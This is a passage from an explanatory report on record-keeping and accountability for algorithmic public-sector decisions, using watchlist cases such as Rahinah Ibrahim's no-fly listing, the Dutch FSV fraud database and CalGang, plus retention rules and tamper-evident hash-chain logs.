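The new letter presents the inference as a belief and gives the facts behind it. It also identifies the gap in the data and explains to the woman what would settle the matter. The score and the threshold stay in the decision record, where the tribunal can check them. The US Department of Agriculture's guidance to states on food benefits (USDA, 2024) likewise includes the aim of making the logic behind individual decisions auditable for appeals.

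The office should still test the letter on a few claimants before sending thousands. It should also send the letter in a language the recipient reads, and phone people who don't reply.

### Do detailed reasons help people cheat?

Some emigrants might learn from this letter to send in a forged ferry ticket, but forgery is a crime, and the office can detect it by asking the ferry company. Residents have real tickets or can easily prove their presence in another way. At the threshold of 70, a vague letter would make false claims harder for 750 emigrants, but it would also withhold help from 1,000 residents.

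The publisher of the assessment booklet in the Idaho case raised a similar objection. Participants could look at the booklet's questions but not copy them or use them at a hearing, partly because the publisher feared "teaching to the test". The judge answered that a few points could change a budget by thousands of dollars and that nobody could prove a scoring error without the booklet. The state could limit any harm from disclosure by releasing only the relevant pages under a confidentiality order.

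As with the threshold, the office can reasonably leave out of its letters the other rules that select cases for a check. An emigrant who knew that the program flags absences of more than 12 weeks could fly back every 11 weeks. But the office can't reasonably withhold a limit that the law sets, since people are allowed to plan around it. It also can't reasonably withhold the facts about a person's own case once it proposes to take their money.

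Secrecy doesn't prevent gaming either. The Reddit users advised each other to show that they owned property and to avoid any hint that they might want to immigrate. Das and colleagues suggest that such guesswork may encourage applicants to misrepresent themselves, which would lead to more checks and longer delays for everyone. They did not measure this, but applicants who don't know what officials are looking for could plausibly repeat whatever worked for somebody else. The case for secrecy is strongest where a warning would defeat the purpose of the decision. Security agencies make this argument about watchlists, and people on those lists may never find out.

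## Watchlists and risk lists whose subjects are not told

The woman in the invented case at least knew that her allowance had stopped. If the benefits office had instead put her on a list of suspected fraudsters on 9 June, she would have kept her money and received no letter. Officials might then have taken months over her next claim, or asked her for twice as many documents as other people, and she would have had no reason to suspect that she was on a list.

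An entry on a list also lasts longer than most decisions. Her suspension would have ended by 9 August, but an entry stays until somebody removes it, and by then other agencies may hold copies. A record of what one clerk did on one morning is therefore not enough, and the office needs one that covers the entry from nomination to removal. Somebody else has to check it because the woman can't.

### The wrong boxes on a form

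In November 2004 an FBI agent nominated Rahinah Ibrahim, a Malaysian doctoral student at Stanford University, to the US government's central terrorist watchlist. That watchlist supplies names to eight others, including the no-fly list and lists used by Canada and Australia, and the nomination form had boxes for choosing among them. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Order for Relief* (2014), the agent ticked the boxes exactly opposite to the instructions, accidentally putting her on the no-fly list. Software passed the entry on, but the agent had made both the nomination and the mistake.

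In January 2005 Ibrahim tried to fly from San Francisco to a conference in Hawaii. Police handcuffed her and held her for about two hours. An official then told her that her name was off the no-fly list, and she flew the next day.

Later that month the State Department revoked Ibrahim's student visa. Hers was in a stack of pending revocations that one official had, with "virtually no derogatory information". To learn why the FBI was investigating these people, the official would have had to phone each agent, and nobody had time. The office decided that the existence of an investigation was reason enough to revoke. When the embassy in Kuala Lumpur asked about Ibrahim, the reply was that she could probably get a visa, but the idea was to "revoke first and resolve the issues later".

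Ibrahim filed a complaint in March 2005. A year later the government answered that it had corrected any records that needed correcting, but it did not tell her whether she was on any list. She sued in 2006. The agent first learned of his mistake at a deposition, eight years after he made it. At the trial in December 2013, the government conceded that she was no threat to national security.

The table shows what an agency should record at each step, and what happened in her case.

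| Step | What to record | What happened to Ibrahim |
|---|---|---|
| Nomination | The lists the official wants, in words as well as ticks | The ticks meant the opposite of what the agent wanted. |
| Evidence | Each fact, its source, and how reliable the source is | The visa office did not know why the FBI was investigating her. |
| Approval | Who checked the nomination, and against what | Anyone who had asked the agent which lists he meant could have caught the error in 2004. |
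| Sharing | Every database that received the entry, with the date | The judge doubted that the government had traced every copy. |
| Review | The date, any new evidence and the result | In 2006 the government found that she did not meet its standard for listing. |
| Expiry | The date on which the entry lapses unless somebody renews it | The State Department keeps the files behind its visa entries at least until the applicant turns 90. |
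| Removal | The reason, and confirmation from every recipient | She heard in 2005 that she was off the no-fly list, but could not confirm it. |

### Nomination by people and by models

US officials normally nominate someone to a watchlist on "reasonable suspicion", meaning that specific facts, and rational inferences from them, make it reasonable to think the person is involved in terrorism. The executive branch wrote this standard for itself, and from 2004 to 2007 each agency had its own procedure for applying it. *Unsealed Decision in Nation's First No Fly Trial*, a statement by Ibrahim's lawyers at McManis Faulkner, says the government used a secret exception to the standard to list her and her eldest daughter. A reviewer therefore learns little from an entry that reads "meets the standard" unless it identifies the version of the standard and any exception used.

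From November 2013 to February 2020, staff at the Dutch tax authority stored "signals" about taxpayers and benefit claimants in a fraud database called the Fraude Signalering Voorziening (FSV). According to *Verwerkingen van persoonsgegevens in de Fraude Signalering Voorziening (FSV)*, a report by the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2021), the signals included anonymous tips, messages from police and municipalities, and the results of fraud-detection algorithms. A signal could be anything from a stranger's tip to proven fraud, and staff sometimes labelled a person a fraudster without a proper investigation.

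Intelligence services separate tips from facts by grading the source from A to F and the information from 1 to 6, so a record can show that a usually reliable informant passed on an improbable story. The record of a model's flag instead needs the model's version, the score, the threshold, and how often such flags are wrong.

The record should also show whether two signals are independent. FSV received results from algorithms, and the tax authority also used FSV in some models that estimated fraud by businesses. In principle, a tip could therefore raise someone's score, and that score could then be entered in FSV as if it were independent evidence.

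Officials can be just as careless when they choose names without an algorithm. CalGang is a shared database in which California police record suspected gang members. Officers could add a person who met two criteria from a list, such as admitting membership or associating with known members. In 2016 the California State Auditor checked the entries of 100 people at four agencies and found that 13 of them should not have been there. The agencies had recorded 563 criteria for these 100 people, and 131 (23%) lacked adequate support. The database also held 42 people whose recorded birth dates made them less than a year old when police added them, an error that a simple age check would have caught. Police had listed 28 of the 42 as having admitted that they were gang members.

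Chicago's Strategic Subject List came from a statistical model that police used to estimate who was most likely to become involved in a shooting, as attacker or victim. In the version they piloted in 2013, they looked for people who had been arrested with someone who later became a homicide victim, or with someone who had been arrested with such a victim. This produced a list of 426 people.

Jessica Saunders, Priscillia Hunt and John Hollywood evaluated the pilot for the research organisation RAND in *Predictions put into practice* (2016). The list included three of the 405 people killed in Chicago over the following year and missed the other 402. In a city of about 2.7 million, people on the list were roughly 47 times as likely as the average resident to be killed, although three deaths are too few for a precise estimate.

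People on the list were about as likely to be shot as people in a comparison group, but more likely to be arrested for a shooting. The researchers suggested that officers may have used the list to look for suspects after a shooting. If so, a list meant partly to identify future victims had become a list of suspects. To detect such a change, the police would have needed to record the purpose of each entry and what officers did with it.

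RAND tested only the first version, and the police said that later ones were better. The later versions gave nearly 400,000 people scores of up to 500. In January 2020 Chicago's inspector general reported that the police had abandoned the model two months earlier. The inspector general found that the scores were unreliable, officers lacked proper training, and the police poorly controlled who could see the scores. The programme could also penalise people for arrests that had never led to a conviction.

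### Screening ten million travellers

Even a far more accurate model would mostly flag the wrong people if the threat it screened for were rare enough. Suppose a program screens 10 million travellers, of whom 100 are real threats. If it detects 99% of the threats and wrongly flags only 0.1% of everyone else, it will flag 99 real threats and about 10,000 other people.

| | Real threats | Harmless travellers |
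|---|---|---|
| Number screened | 100 | 9,999,900 |
| Flagged | 99 | About 10,000 |
| Not flagged | 1 | About 9,989,900 |

Only about 1% of the screening program's 10,099 flags are correct. The invented child-allowance program is much less accurate, yet 43% of its flags at a threshold of 70 are correct, because one claimant in 100 has emigrated, whereas only one traveller in 100,000 is a threat. For half of its flags to be correct, the screening program could flag only 99 harmless travellers, or about one in 100,000.

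Human review helps but doesn't solve the problem. If reviewers clear 90% of the harmless travellers and mistakenly clear 5% of the threats, about 1,000 harmless people and 94 threats remain. The agency should therefore record the result only as a flag, together with the share of such flags that prove correct, and add the person to a watchlist only if someone finds separate evidence. The 99% detection rate is also hard to verify, because an agency that knows of only a handful of real threats has too few cases to test it.

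The EU's Court of Justice faced this problem in *Ligue des droits humains* (C-817/19), decided in June 2022. Under an EU directive, airlines send passengers' booking data to a national unit, which checks the data against police databases and "pre-determined criteria" for suspicious travel. A Belgian human rights group challenged the scheme. The court noted European Commission figures for 2018 and 2019, when individual review found that at least five out of six people flagged by the automated search were false positives.

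The court upheld the directive but interpreted it narrowly. It held that criteria are not pre-determined if a self-learning system can change them or their weights without human intervention or review. It also objected that such systems can be too opaque to show why the program flagged a passenger, which would make it hard for a reviewer to check the flag or for the passenger to challenge it in court.

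The ruling leaves some doubt about a model that learns from old data and then stays fixed. Such a model avoids the first objection because it doesn't change its own criteria, but the second still applies if nobody can explain its flags. A list of readable criteria with dated approvals is much safer legally.

The court required a person to review every match individually, by non-automated means, before the unit passes it on. If the review contradicts the program's result, the authorities must give priority to the review. The unit must also document the review so that others can check whether it was lawful. Reviewing and documenting 10,000 false flags takes a lot of work, which gives an agency a good reason to narrow its criteria.

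### Entries that nobody removes

People could remain suspects in FSV after an investigation had cleared them. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (2021) found that, in the departments that dealt with individuals and small businesses, investigators generally did not report their findings back to the database. Staff also did not delete old signals, some of which they had imported from an earlier system that went back to 2000. By the end, FSV held about half a million signals.

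The data protection authority first counted at least 244,273 people in FSV. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Besluit tot boeteoplegging* (2022), its decision to fine the finance minister €3.7 million, gives a total of more than 270,000. The difference seems to be about 30,000 business owners left out of the first count. Hundreds of those listed were minors. The data protection authority also blamed the tax authority and the ministry for years of carelessness and a discriminatory way of working, according to a document of the Dutch lower house (Tweede Kamer).

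CalGang's rules required police to delete a person's record five years after the last evidence of gang membership. But the auditor found more than 600 people with later deletion dates, many of them over 100 years away. Software should calculate the deletion date from the date of the last evidence and reject dates entered by hand.

An expiry rule can also fail if the listing itself produces the evidence for renewal. Suppose police stop a man more often because he is listed, and note each time that he was with his brother, who is also listed. Each stop could restart the expiry period for both brothers, even if neither has done anything for years. Renewal should require new evidence that doesn't depend on the listing, and the official who renews the entry should have to identify that evidence.

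When a review of the US no-fly list began in July 2006, the list had 71,872 records. Six months later the government concluded that it should have 34,230, less than half as many. A 2007 Department of Justice audit examined 105 records from the central watchlist and found that 38% had errors or inconsistencies that the government's own quality checks had missed. Of 388 complaints that the government closed between January 2005 and February 2007, 20% led it to remove the person from the watchlist, and another 13% came from people it had confused with somebody else. The complaint percentages cover only people who had noticed a problem and complained, so they don't apply to the whole list.

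A national security programme can afford the staff to reread a year's new watchlist records, though agencies may object that they cannot reread everything. The central watchlist was growing by over 20,000 records a month around 2007, or about 240,000 a year. At 15 minutes a record, rereading a year's growth would take 60,000 hours, or a year's work for about 35 full-time officials. An agency should let an entry lapse if nobody has 15 minutes to reread it.

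The EU court applied similar reasoning to passenger data. It held that states may not keep every passenger's data for the directive's full five years. After the first six months, they may keep data only on passengers for whom there is objective evidence of a risk of terrorism or serious crime.

### Correcting one entry in five agencies

Removing an entry from a watchlist does not remove the copies in other databases. The judge in Ibrahim's case compared such copied information to "a bad credit report that will never go away". He found that a correction in the central watchlist would not automatically have erased data already exported from it, for example to the State Department's visa database.

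Suppose the benefits office lists the woman as "suspected fraud, living abroad" on 9 June. She finds out by chance in August, when five other agencies already have the entry, and produces her ferry ticket.

| Agency | How it got the entry | What else it has to undo |
|---|---|---|
| Tax office | Nightly file from the benefits office | A risk score that counted the entry, and the tax audit that followed |
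| Police | Weekly file from the benefits office | Copies in two officers' spreadsheets |
| Housing office | A clerk looked her up | A refused application |
| Border agency | From the police | An instruction to search her luggage whenever she travels |
| Childcare office | By email from the housing office | A printout in a paper file |

The benefits office's own log lists only the first three agencies, because the others received the entry second-hand. This is where the provenance links between organisations become useful. The correction would go like this:

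1. The benefits office marks the entry as wrong from the start, and gives the date and the evidence.
2. It sends the correction, with the entry's number, to the three agencies it supplied. They forward it to anyone they supplied, and report whom they told.
3. Each agency corrects its copy and lists every score and decision that relied on it.
4. Officials recalculate the scores and reopen the decisions. The housing office has to reconsider her application even if it has already deleted the entry.
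5. Each agency blocks the entry's number, so that an old backup or a delayed file cannot bring it back.
6. An official from outside these agencies searches all six systems for her name and date of birth, because a clerk who retyped the entry may have left out its number.

The last step matters because small failure rates add up. If each of the five agencies independently has a 90% chance of doing its part properly, the chance that all five do is only 59% (0.9⁵). Even at 99% each, about one correction in 20 is incomplete.

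The judge ordered something close to this for Ibrahim. The government had to search all its terrorist watchlists and either delete the mistaken 2004 designations or add a correction "in the same paragraph". The position matters because an official who opens the entry may never see a correction in another file. Officials also had to describe under oath what they had done for each list.

Marking the entry as "wrong from the start" in step 1 determines what happens to earlier decisions. If the woman had been abroad in June and had since moved back, the entry would be out of date, but the housing office's refusal might still have been correct. A record marked only "removed" doesn't show whether the entry was wrong from the start or had become out of date.

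The US government was similarly vague with Yonas Fikre, an American citizen who alleged that FBI agents had offered to help get him off the no-fly list if he informed on members of his mosque. The government removed him from the list in 2016 while he was suing. It later declared that he would not be put back on the list based on "currently available information", and argued that the case was over. In *FBI v. Fikre* (2024), the Supreme Court unanimously disagreed, because the declaration did not rule out listing him again if he did the same things in future. The government had not told him what those things were. The court decided only that his case could continue, not whether the original listing was lawful.

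Staff at the Dutch tax authority exported signals from FSV to Excel, where colleagues without authorisation could read them, and the authority shared data with other public bodies and private parties. In early 2022, two years after it switched FSV off, it was still finding out which organisations had received the data. It had written to about 200,000 of the people listed, but had told only about 100,000 of them why they were listed. It told some people that it did not know the reason.

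A replacement system can also inherit the errors. When the tax authority planned a temporary successor to FSV, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (2022) advised it to prevent wrong or discriminatory old information from influencing how new signals were assessed. The Dutch trade publication Computable reported that the tax authority then put the successor on hold.

### What secrecy protects

The judge who criticised Ibrahim's treatment still rejected her lawyers' argument that the government should generally notify people before it lists them. He reasoned that advance notice would help terrorists plan attacks and that publicity would ruin an investigation, as it would with organised crime. He held that agencies may keep their lists secret until they take concrete action that a court can review, such as refusing to let someone board a plane. Due process may then require a remedy.

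The argument for secrecy is strongest for a person who is planning an attack and doesn't know that anyone is watching. But at the accuracy assumed above, hiding the list from 99 such people means hiding it from 10,000 harmless ones, who could often have corrected the mistake. Secrecy can still be justified, because one attack could kill hundreds of people, but somebody else then has to look for the mistakes.

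Waiting for concrete action before telling people they are listed is also a poor rule for lists that affect people without their noticing. People in FSV usually did not know about it, even when a signal had prompted the tax authority to ask them questions. Secrecy achieved little by then, because a taxpayer who gets questions about a return already knows that the authority has doubts and cannot take the return back.

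California's experience suggests that police can often give notice. From 2014, state law required them to tell minors and their parents before adding a minor to CalGang, unless notice would compromise an investigation. The auditor examined 129 cases involving minors at two agencies and found that the agencies had failed to give proper notice in over 70%. A law passed in 2016 extended the duty to adults.

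An agency can also give partial reasons. The judge in Ibrahim's case suggested that the government could provide a general summary, or interview the person about the points of concern without revealing how it knew about them. In 2014, a federal court in Oregon found the redress process inadequate. The government then began telling US citizens and permanent residents who had been barred from a flight whether they were on the no-fly list, and sometimes gave them an unclassified summary of the reasons. The EU court took a similar position on passenger data. Passengers need not see the screening criteria at first, but they must be able to understand how the criteria work well enough to decide whether to sue. In court, the judge must be able to examine all the evidence, and so must the passenger unless state security is at stake.

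### Substitutes for notice

If the person cannot see the evidence, a security-cleared advocate can see it for them. British courts use such "special advocates" in closed hearings. After reading the secret file, however, the advocate generally may not discuss the case with the client without permission. In the invented case, an advocate who read "no return flight" could not ask the woman how she had come home. In a 2009 case about control orders on terrorism suspects, the House of Lords therefore ruled that a suspect must be told enough about the allegations to give the advocate useful instructions.

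Ibrahim had no such advocate for the classified files. Her lawyers got clearance for a lower category of sensitive material but never applied for access to classified documents. The judge read those documents without her side present, upheld the government's refusal to disclose nearly all of them, and rejected her challenge to two later visa refusals, partly on that ground.

Advocates also help only people who know that they have something to challenge. An independent inspector can choose entries at random, including those of people who have never complained, and compare each one with its evidence. The Californian audit checked only 100 people's entries this way. The inspector should also be free to contact the original source. The US unit that handles watchlist complaints does no new fieldwork and relies on existing records, so it can easily miss an error already in the file.

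The inspector also has to be hard to dismiss. The US Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board reviews the government's counterterrorism work. In January 2025 the White House told three of the board's members to resign or face dismissal, The Record reported. The board needs at least three members to finalise policy recommendations or start new inquiries. Beth Williams, a member the White House had not asked to leave, said the board was still "open for business" and had worked without a quorum before, according to Tech Policy Press' *Watching the Watchers*.

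The board did publish a report that November. It described Clearview AI's facial recognition as one of the FBI's key counterterrorism tools and disclosed for the first time that the FBI uses commercially available data (Swift and Dinzeo, 2025, *AI tools central to FBI counterterrorism efforts, US privacy board says*). A face match is an inference that could lead to a nomination, so an inspector would want to know how often such matches are wrong. Williams was right that the board could still disclose facts, but it needed more members to turn them into formal recommendations.

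An inspector depends on access logs, which record who opened, changed or exported an entry. The tax authority's FSV did not keep them. When a member of parliament asked in 2020 about a blacklist that allowed backdating and unlogged changes, ministers replied that the list did not meet legal requirements (Tweede Kamer, 2020). When the tax authority tried to restrict access to FSV in May 2019, it only changed the internal link to the application. With a log, an inspector could have seen whether people were still using the old link and which entries they had copied into Excel.

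The agency can also delay notice instead of abolishing it. When an entry expires, the agency would by default write to tell the person what it had suspected, who had received the entry and how to claim for any harm. To delay notice further, it would have to give the inspector a reason and a new date.

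## Keeping records complete, unaltered and long enough

An inspector or a tribunal usually needs a record months or years after it was made. By then the office may have deleted it, a manager may have edited it, or the contractor that held it may have gone bankrupt.

### Why six months is too short

The EU's AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system (Article 19) and its deployer, here the benefits office (Article 26), to keep the system's logs for at least six months. The period must also be "appropriate to the intended purpose" of the system, and other laws can set a different one, according to Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which reproduces the current text. An office that deletes everything after six months may therefore break the rule. Many offices will probably do so anyway, because a fixed period is easier to program than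 an "appropriate" one.

That is a short time compared with the time limits for British benefit appeals. A claimant usually has to ask the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) to reconsider a decision before appealing. The Upper Tribunal's *TR & Anor v Secretary of State for Work and Pensions (ESA)* (2025) explains that after 13 months the claimant can ask only on special grounds. Once DWP has answered, the claimant has one month to appeal, and a tribunal can extend this by up to 12 months, according to the Upper Tribunal's *SC v Secretary of State for Work and Pensions* (2025).

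The table applies these deadlines to the woman in the invented case. It assumes that she needs every extension, that the office takes two months to reconsider, and that the tribunal takes a year to hear the appeal.

| Event | Latest date | Months since the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Suspension | 9 June, year 1 | 0 |
| The AI Act's minimum for logs runs out | 9 December, year 1 | 6 |
| She asks the office to reconsider | 9 July, year 2 | 13 |
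| The office refuses | 9 September, year 2 | 15 |
| She appeals | 9 October, year 3 | 28 |
| The tribunal hears the case | 9 October, year 4 | 40 |

Few people take this long, but those who do often have a reason. In the *SC* case, the claimant wanted help with her appeal and her first adviser died. The tribunal received the appeal in June 2024, two weeks after the last possible date. To decide whether to accept it, the tribunal relied partly on DWP's records of four phone calls. The earliest call was in June 2023, so if DWP had kept call records for only six months, it would have deleted that one before the appeal arrived.

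### Challenges and debts that reach back years

People in Britain can also challenge a benefit decision at any time for "official error", such as a mistake of law. In 2025 the Upper Tribunal sent back two benefit decisions, from May 2017 and April 2018, for new hearings. The new tribunals must consider each claimant's health on the date of the original decision. The judges did not have the 2018 decision letter and had to rely on what both sides agreed it said. They accepted that people could now revive very old cases, but expected little chaos because each claimant can appeal against the original decision only once.

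Offices sometimes look back over several years, as HMRC did with its five-year search and Australia did with Robodebt. An office should keep its own records for at least as far back as it can review a person's case. Otherwise the claimant has to prove what happened after the office's records are gone.

DWP now faces this problem with Carer's Allowance, a benefit for people who look after a disabled person and earn no more than a weekly limit. When earnings fluctuate, staff may average them, and an average above the limit can leave the carer owing money to DWP. DWP's *Government Response to the Independent Review of Carer's Allowance Overpayments* accepted that the staff guidance on averaging had been wrong since 2015. In April 2026 DWP began reassessing over 200,000 cases, and it expects to reduce, cancel or refund the debts of about 25,000 carers. The government has set aside £75 million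 for this, or up to £375 a case.

In some older cases DWP may no longer have the information. In UK Parliament's *Progress on responding to the recommendations from the Independent Review into overpayments* (2026), a minister blamed the GDPR, which allows an organisation to keep personal data only as long as it needs them. Carers in those cases will have to come forward through an online form, which DWP planned to open in late 2026. That October, another minister said DWP has everything it needs in "the vast majority of cases", according to UK Parliament's *Carer's Allowance* (2026). But if it lacked information in one case in 20, that would be 10,000 cases.

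The GDPR is a weak excuse for disposing of records. In a new internal standard that took effect two weeks before the first minister's statement, DWP (2026) tells staff that data protection law sets no retention periods and "is not the basis for disposal decisions". DWP chooses the periods itself, mainly according to what it needs the records for, and correcting its own mistakes is a legitimate need.

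Keeping the old files longer would have helped only if they showed how staff had averaged the earnings. DWP now tells staff to record whether they averaged earnings and, if so, how.

### A rule for retention

An office should keep the records of a decision until the last possible challenge has ended, plus a margin for late post, illness and slow tribunals. DWP's *Customer Records Retention Schedule* (2026) comes close to this for most benefits. DWP normally keeps records for 24 months after its "live interest" in a case ends, and an open appeal, debt or fraud investigation counts as live interest. If someone repays a debt over ten years, for example, DWP keeps the file for 12 years. Since a claimant normally has at most 13 months to take the next step, the 24-month period leaves a margin of 11 months.

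DWP keeps the documents for one type of complex case for five years, because appeals are likely and the evidence might be impossible to collect again. But it keeps text messages for only 90 days. Suppose an office warned a claimant by text and she says the text never arrived. Unless somebody had copied the message into her file, the evidence would be gone ten months before her last chance to ask for a reconsideration.

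The rule needs some additions for decisions based on a model. Many decisions share the same program version and input files, so the office has to keep these until the retention dates of all those decisions have passed. The AI Act requires providers to keep technical documentation for ten years, but it uses the wrong starting point, the date the system goes on the market or into use. If a system starts in January 2028, the provider may discard the documentation in January 2038, four months after somebody loses a benefit in September 2037.

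For secret listings, the retention period should start when the person learns of the entry, because a mistake like the one in Rahinah Ibrahim's case can stay hidden for years.

People can bring some challenges at any time, but an office can't keep everything forever. It could keep the ten-question record for as long as it can still collect the debt or reopen the case, and delete bulkier material, such as full prompts and scanned letters, sooner. Once it deletes that material, it can no longer replay the inference. If it has deleted something a claimant needs, it should accept the claimant's account unless it has a good reason to doubt it.

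An office also needs a way to stop routine deletion once it suspects that a rule was wrong, because every further week of deletion removes evidence about people it may owe money. DWP's standard provides for this with a "destruction embargo". The standard also forbids staff to keep customer records "just in case", which is sensible for papers with no foreseeable use. Keeping a record until an appeal deadline has passed does not break that rule, because the deadline is foreseeable.

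### What storage costs

Storage space is rarely an obstacle to keeping complete records for years. A decision record, its log entries and one person's input data might take up 50 kilobytes. A million such decisions a year would take up 50 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary phone. Three copies of ten years' records would take up 1.5 terabytes.

Scanned letters or long prompts for a language model could raise the size to 5 megabytes a decision, or 5 terabytes a year, which still fits on a few hard drives. Some systems produce far more. Chappidi and colleagues mention mobile apps that generated gigabytes of audit data in minutes. A benefits office spends more on the staff who secure the records, search them, and black out other people's details before disclosure than on storage.

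### Showing that nobody altered a record

A hash is a short value calculated from a file's contents, and it can show whether the file has changed. But if the office stores a record and its hash together, anyone who can edit the record can also replace the hash. A hash chain makes this harder because the office calculates each entry's hash from the entry's text and the previous hash.

Here is part of the log for 9 June. Real hashes are much longer, typically 64 characters.

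| Entry | Previous hash | New hash |
|---|---|---|
| 02.14: program gives a score of 83 | e05a | 7c1e |
| 10.02: clerk 4417 opens the case | 7c1e | b940 |
| 10.03: clerk 4417 suspends the allowance | b940 | 2fd8 |

Suppose a manager later changes 10.02 to 09.40, so that the clerk seems to have spent 23 minutes on the case. That entry's hash changes from b940 to 51a3. The entry for 10.03 still contains b940, so anyone who recalculates the chain will find the mismatch.

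A manager with full control of the system could recalculate every later hash too, and the chain would look consistent again. The office therefore sends its latest hash every evening to an outside body, such as the national audit office. If the outside body received 2fd8 on 9 June, a rewritten chain will not match it. The outside body learns nothing about any claimant, since nobody can turn a hash back into the text. It should publish the hashes it receives, so that the office can't show one version of the chain to the auditor and another to a court. The manager could still alter an entry before the office sends the evening hash, so the office might send its hash every hour.

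Such a chain would expose the kind of tampering described by one practitioner whom Chappidi and colleagues surveyed. The practitioner's colleagues changed records in bulk to meet their performance targets, then changed them back after the audit. With a chain, the altered records would not match the earlier hashes during the audit.

To check one entry in a hash chain of a million, the tribunal would have to recalculate every hash from the woman's record to the latest one. A Merkle tree makes the proof much shorter.

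1. The office calculates a hash of each record.
2. It joins the hashes in pairs and calculates a new hash of each pair, which halves their number.
3. It repeats this until only one hash, called the root, is left. For a million records this takes 20 rounds, because 2²⁰ is 1,048,576.
4. It sends the root to the outside body.
5. To prove that the woman's record was in the tree, it gives the tribunal the record and the 20 hashes that were joined with hers on the way up, one from each round.
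6. The tribunal repeats the 20 calculations and compares the result with the root that the outside body holds.

With only four records, A, B, C and D, the proof for C needs two hashes, the hash of D and the joint hash of A and B. With a million records, a proof needs 20 hashes, which take up 640 bytes at the usual 32 bytes each. The tribunal doesn't have to see anybody else's file.

Somebody who knows the rest of a record could work out its score by trying each value from 0 to 100 until the hash matches. Adding a long random number to each record before hashing prevents this. When the retention period ends, the office deletes the record and its random number but keeps the hash, so the proofs for other people's records still work. To correct a record, the office adds a new entry that refers to the old one, and shows the two together.

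### What a perfect chain cannot prove

The hash chain shows that nobody changed an entry after the outside body received the hash, but not that the entry was true when the clerk made it.

They also can't show that the log is complete. Brandes cites a result by Zhao and colleagues that a record written only by the organisation under audit can't show that nothing was left out. Numbering the entries would reveal that somebody had removed entry 5,012, but not that a clerk never logged a phone call.

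An auditor can find omissions only by comparing the office's records with records that somebody else made. Suppose a different team's payment system shows 1,240 suspensions in June, but the office has only 1,228 decision records. Twelve people then lost money without a record of the decision. The letter to the claimant can also help if it includes the number and hash of her decision record, because the office can't later pretend that the record never existed.

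Scanning can also lose information before the record is hashed. DWP's standard tells staff to destroy most paper documents within four weeks of scanning them. If the scanner skipped the second page of a doctor's letter, checking the hash would show that the scan was unaltered, but not that a page was missing. Someone should compare a sample of scans with the originals before staff destroy the paper.

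### When a contractor holds the records

Many offices don't hold their own logs, because a company runs the system for them. The AI Act's retention duties apply to providers and deployers only "to the extent such logs are under their control". If a subcontractor holds the logs, the company and the office may each say they are not responsible for keeping them.

The Act's other provisions help an office only a little. Article 21 lets a regulator demand logs from the provider, but only those the provider controls, and doesn't give claimants the same right. Article 18 leaves each country to decide how technical documentation stays available if the provider goes bankrupt, and does not mention logs. Article 25 requires a provider to have written agreements with its component suppliers, and lets the EU's AI Office publish voluntary model terms for these. It does not cover the contract under which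 a benefits office buys a finished system, so the office has to negotiate that contract itself.

The contract could include these terms.

| Situation | What the contractor agrees to |
|---|---|
| A claimant appeals | To hand over the full log of her case within five working days, without an extra fee |
| The contract ends | To export all records in a format that the office's own software can read, and to delete its copies only after the office has checked the export |
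| The contractor claims a trade secret | To let courts, auditors and regulators see the material anyway, under a confidentiality order if necessary |
| The contractor becomes insolvent | To have left a current copy of the program, with instructions for running it, with an independent third party |
| A subcontractor stores the logs | To bind the subcontractor to the same terms |

The most useful protection is probably for the office to copy the logs to its own computers every night. A contractor in a dispute about its program has a reason to delay handing over evidence against itself, and an administrator winding up a bankrupt contractor may switch off the servers to save money. If the copy is encrypted, the office also needs the keys. Once a year it should pick ten decisions at random and try to reconstruct them without the contractor's help, because discovering during a lawsuit that evidence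 is missing can lose the office the case.

### Logs as sensitive data

The woman's file shows when she travelled, that her father was ill, and that she had no employer. A thief who broke into the office's records could learn similar things about 100,000 people, and the longer the office keeps the records, the more there is to steal. Logging software can also let attackers in. Chappidi and colleagues cite a flaw in log4j, a widely used logging tool, that put many systems at risk.

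The office can reduce the danger by keeping less about people it never flagged. At a threshold of 70, the program flags 1,750 of the 100,000 people. They may appeal, so the office needs their full records. It could also keep the records of 2,000 others, chosen at random, and delete the rest after a few weeks, once it has checked that the run worked. It would hold detailed records on 3,750 people instead of 100,000. This works only if the program scores each person separately, unlike the one in Houston.

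The office shouldn't delete the sample too, because auditors need it to find missed emigrants and to compare groups. Chappidi and colleagues mention a British police force that deleted the face images of people its recognition system did not match. The deletion protected those people's privacy but made the system's fairness harder to assess.

The office can also store names separately from the rest of each record, and log who opens a file. Refusing new uses of the records is harder. For example, a fraud team might want to search a log of phone calls to the benefits office for nervous callers. If the office allows this, some claimants will stop phoning. Any new use should need the same written approval as a change to the system.

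### How record-keeping changes the work

The logs also record what clerks do. In 1993 the researcher Philip Agre used the word "capture" for the way organisations rearrange work so that computers can track it. Chappidi and colleagues call this process "accountability capture" when its purpose is accountability. An organisation decides which actions to record and how they fit together, makes staff work that way, installs the logging and analyses the results, while staff adapt their work to what the log records.

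Suppose the benefits office decides that opening the wage register counts as checking a claimant's wages. A clerk who phones the employer instead gets better evidence, but the log shows no check. Clerks will soon learn to open the register and stop phoning. The office could prevent this by adding a field for other evidence and sitting with a few clerks each year to see what useful work the log misses.

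The survey by Chappidi and colleagues shows that such effects are common, though not usually unwelcome. They used Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, to recruit 100 people who worked with algorithmic systems.

- 58% said record-keeping had changed their organisation, and 50 of those 58 people called the changes positive.
- 22% said employees had changed their behaviour, for example by entering customers' details more carefully.
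- 23 people said that employees had tried to resist or evade the record-keeping.
- 47% said their organisation used records to monitor or improve staff performance.
- 16% said their organisation had to record things it would prefer not to.

A few described colleagues who became depressed or worked less, and one wrote of an "Orwellian feeling".

These figures are a rough guide for a benefits office. Probably few respondents worked in government, since the sectors Chappidi and colleagues name are commerce, professional services and finance. Most had five years' experience or less, and they were reporting their own impressions. Civil servants may have stronger job protection than these respondents but less say over which software they use.

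The earlier suggestions for checking human review, such as timing clerks and planting test cases, could easily cause the same resentment. The office should tell clerks in writing what it will use the logs for. It could report review times and test results by team, and open an individual clerk's log only to investigate an appeal or suspected misconduct, although this would make a single careless clerk harder to spot.

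Some evasion has simpler causes. One respondent said colleagues avoided the records because they struggled with the technology, a problem training could fix. Others recommended explaining to staff why the organisation collects the data. The office can also remove compulsory fields that nobody has used in an appeal, an audit or a correction for several years.

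## Using the records as evidence in court

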